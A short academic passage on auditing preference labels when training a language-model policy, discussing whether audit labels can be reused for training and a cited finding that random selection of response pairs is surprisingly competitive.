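Audit labels can also help train the policy if the developer does not need to keep them for testing. With strong language models, part of the audit could then require almost no extra labelling. Oh and colleagues note that simple selection methods, such as the random choice in their tests, can be surprisingly competitive when the model's own responses are already varied and relevant. However, their random pairs came from the current policy, and such pairs require the least extra labelling to audit but are also the least likely to contain an error that does not yet affect the policy's behaviour.
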